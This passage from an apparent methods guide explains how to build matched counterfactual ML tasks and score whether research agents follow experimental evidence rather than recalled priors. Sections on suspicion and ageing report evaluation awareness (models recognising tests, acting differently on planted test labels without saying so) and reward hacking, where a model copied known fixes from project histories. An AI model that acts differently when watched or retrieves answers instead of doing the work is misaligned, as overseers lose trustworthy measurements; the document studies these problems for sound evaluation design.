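The method that works should also be fairly ordinary. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes repeated runs of one research agent on six scientific benchmarks. Gains from routine engineering were similar across runs. But on one benchmark, the gain depended on a non-obvious change to the training objective, which the agent found in only two of four runs. If a variant requires an insight like that, an agent could drop the failed technique at once and still score badly.

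The original task needs the same scrutiny. Zhang and Li found 22 biology questions that could be answered by computing a simple statistic from the supplied data, and had to drop four because the data did not support the official answer. The same mistake here would be to use an original task in which the famous technique doesn't help the agent's starting network. The designer should also try the technique at the settings an agent is likely to choose. Flips at a probability of 0.2, or layer normalization placed after a layer with a bias, might work well enough that an agent could reasonably keep them.

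Finally, the designer should try some agents that do no research at all. Zhu and colleagues examined a test for airline customer-service agents in which some requests were impossible. An agent that returned empty responses succeeded on 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The equivalent here is a script that deletes every normalization layer without training anything. It would get full marks on a variant in which normalization fails, and only the original task would reveal that it had done no research. The designer should therefore check that no fixed edit does well on both versions.

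### Matching the difficulty

A lower score on the variant doesn't show that the agent relied on recall if the variant is also harder. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could work out scientific laws from data, with some laws in their original form and some altered. Given four observations, GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact formula in 66.7% of attempts on well-known laws and in none on the altered versions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model's expectations from familiar laws interfered, but they also point out that four observations are enough to fit many of the original laws and too few to determine the altered ones. An agent with no preconceptions might have failed too. For laws taken from recent papers, which the model was less likely to know, the gap was smaller, with 20.8% on the originals and 9.7% on the altered versions.

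In a machine learning task, the designer can compare the two versions on the reference solver's best score, the number of edits it needs, and the size of the technique's effect. The effect size is easy to get wrong. In Wu and He's comparison with group normalization, batch normalization's harm at the smallest batch size was about 20 times its benefit at the largest. If the agent starts from group normalization in both versions, it can see the harm in a single run but will struggle to see the benefit. An agent that followed its results could then look good on the variant and poor on the original.

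Synthetic data make matching easier, because the designer chooses the size of each effect. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes three artificial tasks that test whether agents exploit flaws in a dataset. In one, each row of a table belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. The number to predict is the sum of a linear function of 50 features, a fixed offset for that entity, and noise. Prasad and colleagues scaled these parts to make up about 40%, 40% and 20% of the variance, so they knew in advance that a model using only the features would leave about 60% unexplained, and that a model that also used the offsets would leave about 20%. The designer of a counterfactual variant could similarly adjust the noise until the reference solvers reach, say, 90% accuracy in both versions.

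To check the planted flaw, Prasad and colleagues generated another test set, which the agents never saw. It contained new entities whose offsets no model could have learned, and exploiting the flaw did not help on it. In a counterfactual variant, by contrast, the technique must do the same harm on the validation data the agent sees as on the hidden data used for the final score. Otherwise the agent could measure a benefit from the technique and be right to keep it.

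Some difference in difficulty will probably remain. Including an unfamiliar technique with the same effect can help control for it. Suppose the starting code offers an optional layer with an invented name, and both this layer and batch normalization lower accuracy by three points on this task. If agents drop the unknown layer after a bad run but keep batch normalization after an equally bad one, the difficulty of reading the results cannot explain why they treat the two differently.

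### How many runs the harm takes to show

The designer has to check that the agent's budget is large enough to distinguish the harm the technique causes from the variation between random seeds. The seed determines a run's initial weights and data order, so results differ somewhat from one seed to another.

The standard calculation compares two groups of runs, called arms, one with the technique and one without. The number of runs needed in each arm is approximately

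n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference in score. The value z₁ depends on how often the researcher will accept a false alarm, and z₂ on how often the test should detect a real difference. *Statistical primer* gives 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.842 for 80% power, which means detecting a real difference four times in five. With these values, n is about 15.7 × σ²/Δ².

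Suppose σ is 0.8 points. Detecting a harm of 1 point then takes n = 15.7 × 0.64, or about ten runs per arm. Because n is inversely proportional to the square of the harm, halving the harm quadruples the number of runs. A harm of 3 points takes a ninth as many runs as a harm of 1 point, about 1.1 per arm, which rounds up to two.

In some pilot studies by Prasad and colleagues, the agent had at most five hours, and each experiment it ran could take up to ten minutes. That is enough time for 30 full-length experiments, one after another.

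| Harm (points) | Runs per arm | Time for both arms | Chance that one run per arm points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 13 h 20 min | 33% |
| 1 | 10 | 3 h 20 min | 19% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 h | 4% |
| 3 | 2 | 40 min | 0.4% |

Even an agent that used this whole budget on the question could not reliably detect a harm of half a point. Detecting a 1-point harm would take two thirds of the budget, and a sensible agent would rarely use that much on one question. The last column applies to an agent that trains once with the technique and once without, and keeps whichever version scores higher. If the harm is 1 point, this agent will keep the failed technique about one time in five, and a grader would record that as persistence even though the agent followed its results.

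The formula assumes σ is already known, so it is too optimistic for very small numbers of runs. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends exact calculations when there are fewer than about 30 in each group. At ten runs per arm, the correction adds only one or two runs. But with two runs per arm, an agent that had to estimate the noise from those four runs, using an ordinary t-test, would detect a 3-point harm only about 52% of the time. Three runs per arm would raise this to 92%.

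The designer can avoid most of this problem by training the starting network about 20 times and giving the agent the standard deviation. Two runs per arm then detect a 3-point harm about 96% of the time. This is a small concession, since a good research team would know its own noise level. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a framework that measures seed noise before crediting an agent with any improvement, then repeats the best result with new seeds.

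Noise varies a lot between kinds of task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, reports a standard deviation between seeds of about five percentage points. With that much noise, detecting a two-point difference takes about 99 seeds per arm, so reinforcement learning is a poor setting for a counterfactual variant unless the harm is very large. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, also warn that statistical tests for comparing arms can misstate their error rates when the data break the usual assumptions. That could easily happen here, since a technique that fails may make training less stable as well as reduce accuracy, so the designer should measure the noise in both arms.

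The technique should arguably not reduce accuracy too far, because an agent that sees accuracy collapse to chance may reasonably look for a bug. A drop of about four times the standard deviation across seeds seems a reasonable minimum. For flip augmentation, mixing in images whose labels stay correct when mirrored produces a drop between these extremes.

### When the agent remembers the exception

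An agent can pass a counterfactual variant from memory if it already knows that the technique fails under those conditions. For example, an agent that has read that batch normalization works poorly with tiny batches may see a batch size of two and switch methods before training anything. Switching is good engineering, but the test then doesn't measure whether the agent would have followed its own results.

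The most direct remedy is to use a cause of failure that nobody has written about, such as a label that depends only on the magnitude of the input. This makes the task more artificial, since few engineers need to classify patterns by magnitude alone. An agent could also work out the answer from the task description. If the description says that the network must separate loud recordings from quiet ones, a capable model may realise immediately that normalizing each recording would remove the loudness. Calling the classes 0 and 1 makes this much less likely, and labels in real datasets are often just as uninformative.

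Neutral names can also hide the technique itself. Zhang and Li tried something similar on ten of their biology tasks, replacing every gene name in the data and text with a meaningless identifier. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, but accuracy with data barely changed, so the agents could still do the analysis. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, renaming the genes raised the share of runs that followed it from 58% to 93%. This is good evidence that the names had kept agents from following the data, though removing names also removes information that helps agents interpret it.

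Renaming batch normalization "module A" is less convincing, because an agent that can read the code will recognise the formula. To hide it, the designer would have to supply the layer as a compiled file, and researchers seldom work with layers they cannot inspect. Worse, the new name removes the expectation that the variant is meant to contradict. Renaming is more useful as a comparison, because if agents drop module A but keep batch normalization when both do the same harm, the name probably explains the difference.

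A prior-only run is separate from the main task, so it does not make that task less realistic. *SciGame* includes one for every task. For a counterfactual variant, the designer would supply the task files, forbid training and ask whether the final network should use the target technique. Suppose an agent chooses batch normalization in 19 of 20 such runs on the original task and in 18 of 20 on the variant. The files then reveal little about the failure, and the agent expects the technique to work in both tasks. If it instead chooses batch normalization in only 6 of the 20 variant runs, it has either remembered the exception or found a clue in the files.

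A prior-only run will not detect an agent that remembers the exception only after seeing a bad result. This hardly matters, because the agent still changed its mind in response to the result and then drew on memory to explain it, as experienced researchers often do. The best combination is probably an unpublished cause of failure, checked with a prior-only run, plus neutral names as an additional comparison if the budget allows.

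### Clues and suspicion

Task files can give the answer away. A folder might be called "bn_fails", or the designer might have left a code comment excusing the batch size. Zhang and Li found that even a compressed file's metadata can reveal an edit. If the designer made the variant by editing the original project, the version history may contain the exact change. Jain describes a remedy in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit of coding tests by the software company Cursor. Before each run, Cursor's software deletes the project's history and starts a new one with a single entry. It also blocks internet access except to approved package sources.

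An agent may also notice that its environment contradicts the task description. In one task that Jain examined, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The copy of jq on its machine was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the published solution. A variant described as short of memory would have a similar flaw if it ran on a processor with 80 gigabytes free. The agent can check the free memory with one command, so the limit has to be real.

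Models are fairly good at telling a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from both and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which the best score on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95. They regard these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted.

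Some models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

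Much of the suspicion comes from the subject of those tasks. When Souly and colleagues ran everyday coding jobs through the same simulated workplace, the models could hardly distinguish the results from records of real use, and the most accurate model was right 62% of the time. Training an image classifier is also an everyday job, and real autoresearch normally uses fixed scoring programs and time limits, so a well-built variant should attract less suspicion than a sabotage scenario. Nobody appears to have measured this directly.

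Reading the agent's log for signs of suspicion is not enough, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Ivanov quotes a report on GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In some tasks, METR planted fake labels stating the kind of test. GPT-5 refused more often when the label referred to dangerous cyber capabilities or gave refusal as the desired behaviour, but it rarely mentioned the label in its final output. Research reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also suggests that what a model learns about tests in training may change its behaviour without appearing in its reasoning.

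An agent that suspects a test would probably check a famous technique more carefully than it does in ordinary work, so its score would overstate how careful it usually is. It might also mistake the bad result for a planted bug. Because the original and the variant are both tests, some suspicion of both does only limited harm to the comparison, but greater suspicion of the variant is a serious problem. To check for this, the designer can adapt a method from Li et al. and Souly et al. by showing the model transcripts from pilot runs and asking whether each came from a test. If the model identifies the variant as a test clearly more often than the original, something in the variant looks artificial. It also helps to mix the variants with many ordinary tasks in which famous techniques work as expected.

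### How a published variant ages

Once a designer publishes a variant, later models may train on it. They can then recall that the technique hurts performance there instead of discovering it, so the test loses its value even though the task looks the same.

It is hard to tell from scores alone when this has happened. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the share of public tasks the best models solved in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that is surely real progress, but Jain found that in 63% of its successful solutions on that test, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor blocked access to the project histories and most of the internet. The model copied these fixes during the run rather than recalling them from training, but both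 were possible only because the answers were public.

Reading about a variant can help a model even if it doesn't remember that particular variant. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, argues that training on tests teaches models the patterns that tests share. From counterfactual variants, a model could learn to check batch normalization whenever a benchmark makes it look like the obvious choice. It would then do better on new variants too, though perhaps not in real research.

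Keeping the variants private is the simplest protection. Cursor prefers tests built from private code for this reason, according to Jain. But other researchers cannot check a private task, and these variants need a lot of checking. Privacy is also incomplete when the agent runs on another company's servers, because every run sends that company the task.

A generator can produce a new variant for every run. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) synthesizes the hidden equations in its simulators from the forms of published laws. *BAITBENCH* also draws new data for each repetition, but each of its two regression tasks uses the same coefficients in every dataset, so a model that had learned them from one dataset could use them on the others. A generator should also redraw the coefficients and anything else that an agent could usefully remember.

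Even then, if every variant in the family makes layer normalization fail, a model can learn to leave it out. A better generator would decide at random whether the technique helps or harms and use the same task description in both cases. For instance, it could make the label depend on the pattern in half of the tasks and on the strength in the other half. A model that remembered the whole family would still have to run an experiment to find out which kind of task it had, though it might experiment more readily than usual because it recognised the test.

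Newly discovered causes of failure offer the most protection but take the most work. For one of its collections, *SciGame* uses only laws from papers whose first preprint and journal publication both came after the models' training data ended. The first batch has 24 groups of tasks from 23 papers published between April and September 2026, and Zhao and colleagues can rerun the process for later dates. They caution that they rely on developers' reported cutoff dates. A designer of machine learning tasks would have to wait for someone to discover a new way a famous technique fails, then repeat all the other checks. Even then, a good model might be able to predict the new failure from older papers.

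The best choice for regular use is probably a generator that varies the direction of the effect and uses unpublished seeds. Its code can be public so that others can check it. Designers should repeat the prior-only runs with each new model. The variant is out of date if a model starts to reject the technique on it without running anything, while still choosing the technique on the original.

### Checklist

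| Check | What the designer does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | Trains the starting network with and without the target technique | The technique doesn't help |
| Solvability | Runs a reference solver without the technique, then asks an engineer who doesn't know the answer | The solver scores no better than the technique, or the engineer finds no working method |
| Range of settings | Tries the technique at the settings and positions an agent is likely to choose | It works at some of them |
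| Trivial agents | Submits the starting code unchanged, and a script that always removes the technique | One fixed edit does well on both versions |
| Difficulty | Compares the best scores, the edits needed and the size of the technique's effect | The versions differ in more than the direction of the effect |
| Detectability | Measures seed noise in both arms and calculates the runs needed | The comparison would use up most of the agent's budget |
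| Validation and test data | Measures the harm on both | The harm appears only in the hidden test data |
| Remembered exceptions and clues | Compares prior-only runs on the two versions | The agent rejects the technique more often on the variant |
| Environment | Removes version history and metadata, blocks the web and confirms that any stated limit is real | An agent could find the edit or catch the task description in a contradiction |
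| Suspicion | Shows a model transcripts of pilot runs and asks which came from tests | The model picks out the variant more often than the original |
| Ageing | Repeats the prior-only runs with each new model | A newer model rejects the technique only on the variant |

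## Running matched versions and scoring whether the agent followed the evidence

Once the pair of tasks is fair, the designer has to run the same agent on both and score its answers together. Zhang and Li have published the most complete procedure for this. They built it for questions about biological data, so designers have to adapt it for machine learning tasks, but most of the steps still apply.

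### Four versions of one question

One of Zhang and Li's questions is which gene identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the official answer is PECAM1. The agent gets a file of each gene's activity in each cell.

In advance, Zhang and Li fixed a reference statistic, a calculation that determines which answer the data support. For this question, it is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and the gene with the largest difference wins. In the original file, that gene is PECAM1. They then made three altered copies:

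- The null edit shuffles the order of the cells and genes and renames the cells and donors. PECAM1 still wins.
- The withdrawn version has no PECAM1 data, so the file no longer supports any answer.
- The reversed version exchanges the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so PAX7 wins.

Zhang and Li recomputed the statistic on every file and accepted a copy only if the result was as intended. The edits varied by question. For questions about the most common cell type, for example, they removed cells of that type until another type outnumbered it.

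During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name in the header of a gzip file. The biology files also contained precomputed summaries that would still have described the original data after an edit. Zhang and Li therefore passed every version, including the original, through one program that removed the summaries and standardized the headers. If the original had kept its summaries, their absence would have marked the edited copies.

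Each run started in a fresh sandbox, an isolated workspace with only the task files, no web access and no memory of earlier runs. The prompt was identical for every version. The agent had 40 minutes to write down its answer, its confidence and whether the data supported the answer. Zhang and Li tested three Claude models in Claude Code, two GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's Codex, and a biomedical agent called Biomni running on Claude Sonnet 5. They ran each version of each question three times, or once for Biomni.

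### From answers to a score

Let E be the original data, E₀ the null edit, E₁ the withdrawn version and E₂ the reversed version. The agent's answer on data E is a(E). The original data support answer c, and the reversed data support answer c′. An agent flags a version if it states that the data do not support an answer. Zhang and Li measure three probabilities:

invariance = Pr[a(E₀) = a(E)]

response to withdrawal = Pr[a(E₁) ≠ a(E), or the agent flags E₁]

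response to reversal = Pr[a(E₂) = c′]

Invariance should be about as high as the agreement between two runs on the original data. If it is much lower, the agent is reacting to the editing itself, and its other changes of answer are little evidence that it followed the data. The two response rates together measure what Zhang and Li call responsiveness.

Evidence-grounded accuracy combines responsiveness with an ordinary correct answer:

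EGA = Pr[a(E) = c, and (a(E₁) ≠ a(E) or the agent flags E₁), and a(E₂) = c′].

An agent gets credit only if all three conditions hold in the same matched set of runs. A strict variant replaces the second condition with "the agent flags E₁", because merely switching to another unsupported answer is not a good response.

The matched runs also suggest how the agent reached each correct answer, which runs on the original data alone cannot show. On the tendon question, all 16 runs on the original file gave PECAM1. They break down as follows.

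| Pattern | On withdrawn data | On reversed data | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | Changes its answer or flags the data | Gives the new answer | 3 |
| Eliminated | Keeps its answer without a flag | Gives the new answer | 2 |
| Recalled | Keeps its answer without a flag | Keeps the old answer | 11 |

Accuracy on this question is therefore 16/16 and evidence-grounded accuracy is 3/16. "Eliminated" covers agents that can still rule out the other three genes after PECAM1 is gone. Agents can also react to withdrawal but keep the old answer after reversal, though none did here. Zhang and Li stress that these names describe patterns of behavior and that nobody observed the recall or elimination directly.

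Unreliability alone can also lower evidence-grounded accuracy. The runs in a matched set are separate attempts, so an agent that independently did the right thing 90% of the time on each version would score about 73%. Unreliability probably explains little of the loss here, because repeated runs on the original biology data agreed with each other 98% of the time, and runs on the original agreed with runs on the null edit just as often.

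### Results on 18 questions

Zhang and Li applied the procedure to 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, with these results in percent.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Flags withdrawn data | Follows reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
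| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni | 100 | not run | 28 | 67 | 39 |

The averages given earlier (95% with data, 83% without it and 41% for evidence-grounded accuracy) come from the three Claude Code agents. Fewer than half of their correct answers fit the derived pattern, about a fifth fit the eliminated pattern, and a similar share fit the recalled pattern.

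Haiku has the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, but its lead is uncertain. Some of that lead comes from changing its answer on withdrawn data without flagging anything, and under the strict variant all six agents score between 17% and 28%. There are also so few questions that the 95% intervals for how often an agent follows reversed data are wide, at 52% to 91% for Haiku and 30% to 74% for Sonnet. The gap between ordinary and evidence-grounded accuracy is much better established than the ranking of the agents.

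The 18 questions may also be unusually easy to answer from memory. *HeurekaBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 53% of the questions in the same benchmark without data. The models and prompts differ, but Zhang and Li could use only questions whose answers depend on a single statistic. The answers to six of their 18 questions are marker genes, which are often well known. The Claude models answered 96% of those six correctly without data.

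### Noticing without acting

On the withdrawn tendon data, Opus 5.5 wrote that PECAM1 was not in the gene list but still answered PECAM1 as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting, meaning that the agent observes the change but doesn't let it affect its answer. The Claude agents flagged the withdrawn data in 35% of runs, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

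Much of the agents' failure to respond to the withdrawal of data came from having to pick one of four options, which made a best guess reasonable even without enough evidence. When Zhang and Li added an option that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs on withdrawn data and never on the original data. The credit they earned for the old answer on withdrawn data fell from 77% to 31%.

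The lack of an "insufficient" option explains far less of the agents' failure to respond to reversed data. Without the option, agents followed the reversed data in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. With it, they still kept the old answer in 21%. The small drop is appropriate in one sense, since reversed data do support an answer and "insufficient" would be wrong.

But following the reversed data was not always the best response. In one reversed version, Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, a gene for a light-sensitive protein, from the eye's rod cells to its cone cells. Sonnet found the high values in the cones, concluded, essentially correctly, that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. This test has the same weakness as sabotaging a normalization layer, because the reversed data are biologically wrong and a skeptical expert might reject them too. Zhang and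 Li reply that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only 67% of the time. Agents suspecting an error can therefore explain some of the cases where they kept the old answer, but probably not most.

In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) had earlier swapped the labels "singlet" and "tumor_cluster" in a similar dataset and left the gene measurements unchanged. Many models changed the result back to match the expected biology, or followed the data partway and then overgeneralized. This was a single hand-made test, and an agent could again have had a good reason to distrust the labels.

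Agents also fail to use information they have no reason to distrust. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions into the working environments of three agent benchmarks, then counted how often agents came across the solutions and how often they then opened or used them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs and used it in 37–50%. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, they saw it in over 90% of runs and used it in at most 6.3%. Some agents may have left a file called "solution" alone because using it looked like cheating, so these figures measure inattention imperfectly. More reasoning helped one model, gpt-oss-120b, which used 18% of the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort.

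In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), agents gathered evidence but did not use it in 68% of runs, and revised a belief after a contradictory result in 26%. These figures cover eight scientific fields, but the models, including GPT-4o, are older, and another language model labeled the reasoning steps. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), researchers themselves read the logs of 64 attempts at open research problems and also found agents accepting results despite contradictory evidence.

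### Hiding the names

If prior knowledge keeps agents from following reversed data, removing that knowledge should help. Zhang and Li tested this on ten questions by renaming the genes and deleting other columns that would have revealed the original names. The reference statistic supported the same option as before the renaming on all ten questions.

The Claude agents rose from 58% to 93% on reversed data, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. GPT-5.6-Sol went from 53% to 93% on reversed data and GPT-5.6-Terra from 53% to 87%. The agents improved less on withdrawal, because they could still check the three remaining genes, find that none fitted and choose the missing one.

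Removing the names could have improved results for two reasons. The agent has no prior answer to compete with the data, and it can't suspect that someone has swapped two genes because it doesn't know what either gene normally does. A less direct comparison gives the first explanation little support. Agents followed reversed data in 62% of runs where they had answered correctly without data, and in 57% of the others. If the prior were the only cause, we would expect the first figure to be clearly lower. Zhang and Li call competition from prior knowledge an important explanation, but not the only one.

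Names can also carry knowledge that an analyst ought to use. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) asked Claude to rank drug targets from a table of 100 genes, with and without their names. In colorectal cancer, KRAS ranked first when named and fifth when anonymous. Claude justified the higher rank by citing the success of existing drugs, which was true but not in the table. Across four cancers, hiding the names changed 16% of the top-20 choices, and both rankings recovered the same number of proven targets. Some of the 16% may be ordinary variation between runs.

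The model may also be able to identify something from the data even when its name is hidden. Cuccarese notes that a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS, and advises analysts to look for such clues and rescale, group or drop the columns that contain them. Units, column headings and most values should stay because the model needs them for the analysis.

Anonymizing too much makes a task harder for reasons unrelated to recall. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a steep drop in performance on questions about supplied documents after researchers replaced the names in those documents. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) replaces headings such as "Age" and "Glucose" in machine learning tables with column numbers, which also removes the context a model would use to judge which columns matter.

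In the closest precedent in machine learning, *MLE-bench* (2024) rewrote the descriptions of 75 Kaggle competitions to disguise where they came from. An agent using GPT-4o won medals at almost the same rate, 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals, which suggests it wasn't matching competitions to memorized solutions. The result doesn't show whether the agent relied on famous techniques, because the agent could still recognize an image classification task and use the usual methods.

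### Answer keys and judges

Reversing the data without updating the answer key makes the grader reward the wrong run. After the swap in the tendon file, an agent that reads the data correctly answers PAX7 and gets no marks, while an agent that ignores the data gets full marks for answering PECAM1.

Zhang and Li tested graders by comparing runs that followed the reversed data with runs that did not. They calculated the chance that a grader gave the higher score to the run that followed the data, counting a tie as half. This chance would be close to 1 for a good grader, but it was 0.11 for the benchmark's own score. They also tried language models as judges, giving them the key, a shortened log of the analysis and the final answer. The chance was 0.12 for Opus 5.5 and 0.10 for GPT-5.6-Sol, so access to the log did not help.

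The judges had followed their instructions. When Zhang and Li added to the prompt that matching the key was not enough, and that answers unsupported by the agent's own analysis must score low, Opus rose to 0.83 and GPT-5.6-Sol to 0.73. The new prompt only partly fixed the problem on withdrawn data.

Giving the judge a corrected answer key may not be enough, because the judge may still grade by what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. A more direct instruction reduced the drop from 49 points to 34. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so newer judges may have largely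 overcome this problem. A designer should still check that a judge trained on claims that batch normalization helps will accept a report that it did harm.

In machine learning tasks, a program computes the accuracy of the submitted network, so an agent that drops a harmful technique scores higher. The old answer key, which is based on a published finding, is a problem only when someone uses it to grade the agent's written conclusion.

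Strict numerical grading can also fail an agent that followed the evidence. On a synthetic genetics problem, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 between two groups, and −1.87 after Zhang and Li swapped them. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so it failed both times, although it had followed the change exactly. Zhang and Li therefore also compare the agent's second answer with its first, a measure they call transform consistency. A designer of machine learning tasks can similarly score the choice of technique separately from the final accuracy, because an agent may correctly abandon batch normalization and then implement its replacement badly.

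### The same procedure for a machine learning task

Suppose a program draws pictures of ten hand signs, labeled 0 to 9, and the target technique is flip augmentation. Every version has the same task description and starting code, and the starting code does not use flips.

| Version | Data | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No sign is the mirror image of another, and there are few training pictures | Use flips and report that they help |
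| Null edit | The original with files renamed, pictures reordered and classes renumbered | The same as on the original |
| Withdrawn | The original, with a mirrored copy of every picture already in the training set | Report no measurable difference, with or without flips in the final network |
| Reversed | Two of the ten signs are mirror images of each other | Report that ordinary flips do harm, and leave them out or swap the two labels with each flip |

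In the withdrawn version, flipping a picture only produces one that the training set already contains. In the reversed version, if all signs are equally common, the two mirror-image signs make up 20% of the pictures, so a network that treats mirror images alike can reach at most 90% accuracy. Every picture and label here is correct, unlike in the example with the swapped genes. An agent has also followed the evidence if it looks through the pictures, spots the pair and leaves out flips without training anything.

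The reference statistic is the average validation accuracy with flips minus the average without them. To calculate it, the designer has to train networks and allow for noise, whereas in biology a single calculation on a file gives the result. With 20 runs in each arm and a standard deviation of 0.8 points between seeds, the 95% interval extends about half a point on either side of the measured difference. The designer could decide in advance that flips must raise accuracy by at least 3 points on the original version and lower it by at least 3 on the reversed version, and that the whole interval must lie within 1 point of zero on the withdrawn version.

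The plain formula for evidence-grounded accuracy doesn't suit the withdrawn version. It counts any change of answer as a response to the evidence, but an agent's choice about a useless technique can change by luck. An agent that tossed a coin for every decision would score 12.5%. The designer should use the strict variant and require the agent to report no measurable difference. That report should count only if the log contains runs with and without flips, because an agent can easily make the report without evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes the same problem with AI judges and scores their findings by the reasons they give.

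The designer can avoid drawing attention to flips by asking about them only after the agent has submitted its network. The possible answers should include "not tested". The agent must choose its final network itself, since software that automatically submits the best-scoring version would hide a bad decision. The final choice still does not show whether each result influenced the next experiment. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) investigates this by intervening in the experimental loop.

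A further version can show whether an agent failed to discover the problem or was unable to solve it. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) automatically built pairs of command-line tasks with the same instructions and grader. In the second environment, they changed something that a successful approach had relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed, an adapted one worked and an AI agent could solve it. On one set of 87 pairs, the average success rate of seven models fell from 56% to 40%. The comparison probably favors GPT-5.5, because Singh and colleagues used it to build the changed tasks and to check that they were solvable.

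They also ran the changed tasks with a notice that stated the change but gave no advice, and this recovered a substantial part of the loss. The fraction recovered is

(success with the notice − success without it) / (success on the original − success without the notice).

For the hand signs, the notice would state that ordinary flips lower accuracy on this dataset. If an agent did well on 90% of original runs, 60% of reversed runs and 84% of reversed runs with the notice, the fraction of the drop recovered would be 24/30, or 80%. Most of its failures would come from not discovering the harm or not acting on it, and few from being unable to train a good network without flips. Discovery may be harder here than in the command-line tasks, because a read-only folder produces an error message, while a training run with a harmful technique finishes normally with lower accuracy.

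### An illustration with 100 matched sets

In an invented example, a designer runs an agent once on each of the four versions in 100 matched sets of the hand-sign task. At five hours per run, this takes 2,000 hours of computing. The agent makes the same choice on the null edit as on the original in 95 sets. Two runs on the original agree just as often, so the editing itself has no visible effect.

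On the original, the agent correctly uses flips in 92 sets. Those 92 divide as follows.

| Report on withdrawn version | Choice on reversed version | Sets |
|---|---|---|
| No measurable difference | Drops flips | 46 |
| Flips help | Drops flips | 21 |
| No measurable difference | Keeps flips | 7 |
| Flips help | Keeps flips | 15 |
| Any | No valid network | 3 |

Ordinary accuracy is 92%. Strict evidence-grounded accuracy is 46%, with a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 56% if the sets are independent. If the designer drew only ten datasets and used each one ten times, the interval should be calculated by resampling the datasets, much as Zhang and Li resampled their questions.

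The 21 sets in the second row have the same pattern that suggested elimination in biology, but the agent had nothing to eliminate here. More likely, it trained once with flips and once without on the withdrawn version, and reported a benefit because flips came out slightly ahead by chance, which is poor statistics rather than recall.

In 22 sets, the agent keeps flips on the reversed version, and the designer reads those logs. In eight, the agent trained the same network with and without flips, scored clearly lower with them, and submitted them anyway. Only these eight count as persistence, which means that the agent kept using the target technique despite its own evidence against it. In the other 14, the agent added flips and a larger network in a single edit, saw the overall score rise, and never tested the flips separately, so it had no evidence against them.

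## Testing whether experimental results change the agent's next choice

Building and checking a counterfactual variant takes a lot of work. Permuted feedback is an easier control because it needs no new task. The designer takes the history of a run and randomly shuffles the scores among the configurations. If the agent's next proposal stays the same, the agent was probably not using which configuration earned which score to choose it.

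Suppose an agent has made four training runs on the reversed version of the hand-sign task.

| Run | Real accuracy | Reassigned accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| Starting network with flips | 74.2% | 80.1% |
| Wider network | 83.0% | 77.3% |
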